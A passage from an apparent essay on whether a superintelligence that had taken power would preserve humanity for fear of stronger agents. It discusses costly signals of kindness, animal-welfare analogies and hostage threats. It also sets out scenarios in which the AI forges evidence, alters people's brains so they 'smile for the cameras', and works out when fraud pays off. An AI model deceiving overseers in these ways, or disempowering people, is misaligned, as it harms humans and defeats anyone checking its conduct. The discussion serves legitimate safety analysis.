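| 5% | Refuses | Refuses | The AI has some other motive, such as caring about people |

Merely preserving humanity easily satisfies the basic inequality, but both types would do it, so a superior can't use it to tell them apart. Treatment that distinguishes them must use more than 0.1% of the AI's resources, a million times the estimated share needed to preserve the Earth. A superior that wants proof of real kindness has to look for treatment that uses more than 2%, which no selfish AI in this example will provide.

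Signals that use this many resources could help people a great deal or not at all. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, 0.1% is a hundred million, far more than it would take to make everyone on Earth comfortable. The AI could leave those stars for people to settle. But if the superior only wants evidence of patience, the AI could just as well use the same resources to build a gigantic monument.

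Preserving humanity still has some value to the AI even if it takes few resources, because destroying humanity would be revealing. An AI that kills its makers to save a billionth of its resources must be extremely short-sighted, hostile, or certain that it will never face a superior. Any of these would be a reason not to trust it. So Δ is greater than zero for the lowest level of treatment that a superior would recognize as preservation, but this gives the AI no reason to treat humans any better than that.

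### Smiling for the cameras

All of this assumes that a superior can find out how people are really living. A friend of one advocate of the idea that AIs would preserve their makers objected that the AI might alter people's brains so that they "smile for the cameras". If superiors expect this or forged evidence, they will ignore what they are shown, and even an honest AI will gain nothing by treating people well.

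The advocate admits to having no strong response. The best one is that an AI that preserves its makers wants others to be able to confirm this, so it may invite observers or build durable records. An AI that was faking this would try to do the same, but independent visitors who can go where they like are harder to fool than a distant audience.

Forgery is more tempting the more resources it saves. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of meeting a superior that will take half of its resources if it discovers a fraud. If discovery were certain, the AI's expected loss would be 5% of its resources. Faking people's welfare to save a billionth of its resources is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in fifty million, while faking it to save 1% is worthwhile at any chance below 20%. Forgery therefore threatens generous treatment much more than bare preservation, provided that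 superiors still take the evidence seriously.

A visitor would find harm hardest to recognize in people who had been altered, since they might sincerely say that they are happy. The visitor would need to know what humans used to be like and have a view about which changes are bad for them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns that an AI that preserved humanity might alter people to suit its other preferences, much as people who value nature might still remove its most painful parasites.

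The same page describes many poor ways of giving free people what they want, such as holding humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or isolating people and granting each of them wishes that most would use to ruin their lives. An AI that cared about people slightly might do things like these. An AI that only wanted to satisfy a superior would have a further reason to choose such an option if it took fewer resources and the superior's standard were vague.

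A superior that could inspect the AI's mind might not need to look at how the AI had treated people, because inspection would show whether it had been kind only out of fear. The advocate replies that an AI would be unwilling to open its mind to a stranger that might exploit what it found. That is reasonable between equals, but a superior with complete power over the AI may not need its permission.

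### Who counts as weaker

A rule that protects everyone weaker has to cover many creatures. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, are the most numerous animals, and ecologists estimate that the soil contains about 4.4 × 10²⁰ of them, more than fifty billion for each person. If an AI set aside a billionth of its resources for weaker beings and divided them equally among individuals, people would get almost none. *If Anyone Builds It* also mentions this possibility, describing an AI that builds a paradise for nematodes. If simple programs also count as agents, the AI could create as many of them as it liked and claim credit for treating them well.

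The rule therefore needs a lower limit, and the strong will probably set it. A limit based on the ability to suffer would include people and many animals, but one based on the ability to understand agreements between superintelligences might exclude people as well as worms. A selfish AI will prefer the highest limit that still protects the AI itself and that it thinks its superiors would accept.

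*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a radio message that avoids this problem by protecting an AI's creators in particular. In the message, humans promise to judge the aliens' AIs by the same rule. The rule singles out humans without ranking them above any other species. But "creators" is also ambiguous. It could mean all of humanity or only the staff of one company, and if each AI designs the next, a superintelligence's immediate creator will be another machine. The rule also doesn't protect animals or any weaker species that the AI finds elsewhere.

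### How people treat animals

The United States had roughly 160 million pet dogs and cats in 2024, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association. American slaughterhouses kill close to 10 billion land animals a year, about 60 for each of those pets, and more than nine in ten are chickens. The worldwide total is more than 80 billion a year, and many of these animals spend their lives in crowded sheds or cages.

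People protect the animals they are fond of and keep others alive for as long as they are useful, largely regardless of what the animals are like. Pigs seem to be about as intelligent as dogs, yet Americans slaughter nearly 130 million of them a year. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, as cars replaced them. A few of the remaining horses still do useful work, but others survive because people love horses.

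Usefulness can protect the weak even when the gap in power is very large. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the examples of bees and humans, and of Ethiopian wolves that leave young gelada monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. AI Impacts argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, even though a colony might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. Humans could talk to a superintelligence, so they would have a chance to bargain that ants lack, but they would still need something to offer.

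It is uncertain how much we can learn about other powerful agents from human conduct. Humans are a single species with an unusual history of raising helpless children and living in groups, which may have made them kinder than a typical powerful agent. But humans also eat animals, and a superintelligence would have no such use for people. Much of the suffering on farms exists because better treatment would make meat more expensive, whereas an AI could give people good lives with a tiny part of its resources. Humans' effect on wild animals may be a closer comparison, since people have often destroyed habitats simply because they wanted the land.

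Human conduct is also a poor test of the prudential argument, because hardly anyone expects a stronger species to punish them for how they treat chickens. Religion is the closest thing to a test, since billions of people believe in a God who watches and judges them. Major religious traditions condemn some forms of cruelty to animals, but most believers think God allows them to eat meat. If their belief affects how they treat animals, it does so only to the extent that they think God cares about animals. An AI that feared a superior would likewise have to guess how much that superior cared about humans.

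### Whether survival would be worth having

Ethical views that give priority to preventing suffering can rank survival on bad terms below extinction. If ten billion people lived for a million years in conditions slightly worse than not existing, someone who adds up good and bad experiences would judge this much worse than quick extinction. If their lives were slightly better than not existing, the judgment would reverse, so small differences in how the AI treated people could matter enormously.

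A superior that cares about weaker beings might also make things worse for them. The *Notes* mention that an AI, or someone who pays it, could threaten to harm people to influence others, and that this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. The more a superior cares about people, the more valuable they are as hostages. A superior could discourage such threats by refusing ever to give in to them, but only if the hostage-taker believed the refusal.

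The opposing view is that such outcomes are unlikely and that survivors may later win better terms, while extinction is permanent. Keeping people comfortable would take a superintelligence few more resources than keeping them miserable, so it would have no reason to make them miserable unless it gained something from their suffering. Even people in very bad conditions usually want to go on living. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs trained on human writing might come to care about humanity about as much as people would care about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't want to let the octopuses die out or be treated poorly if protecting them were safe and took almost no resources. This hope depends on the AI having at least a little goodwill of its own, which an AI that acted only from fear of a superior would lack.
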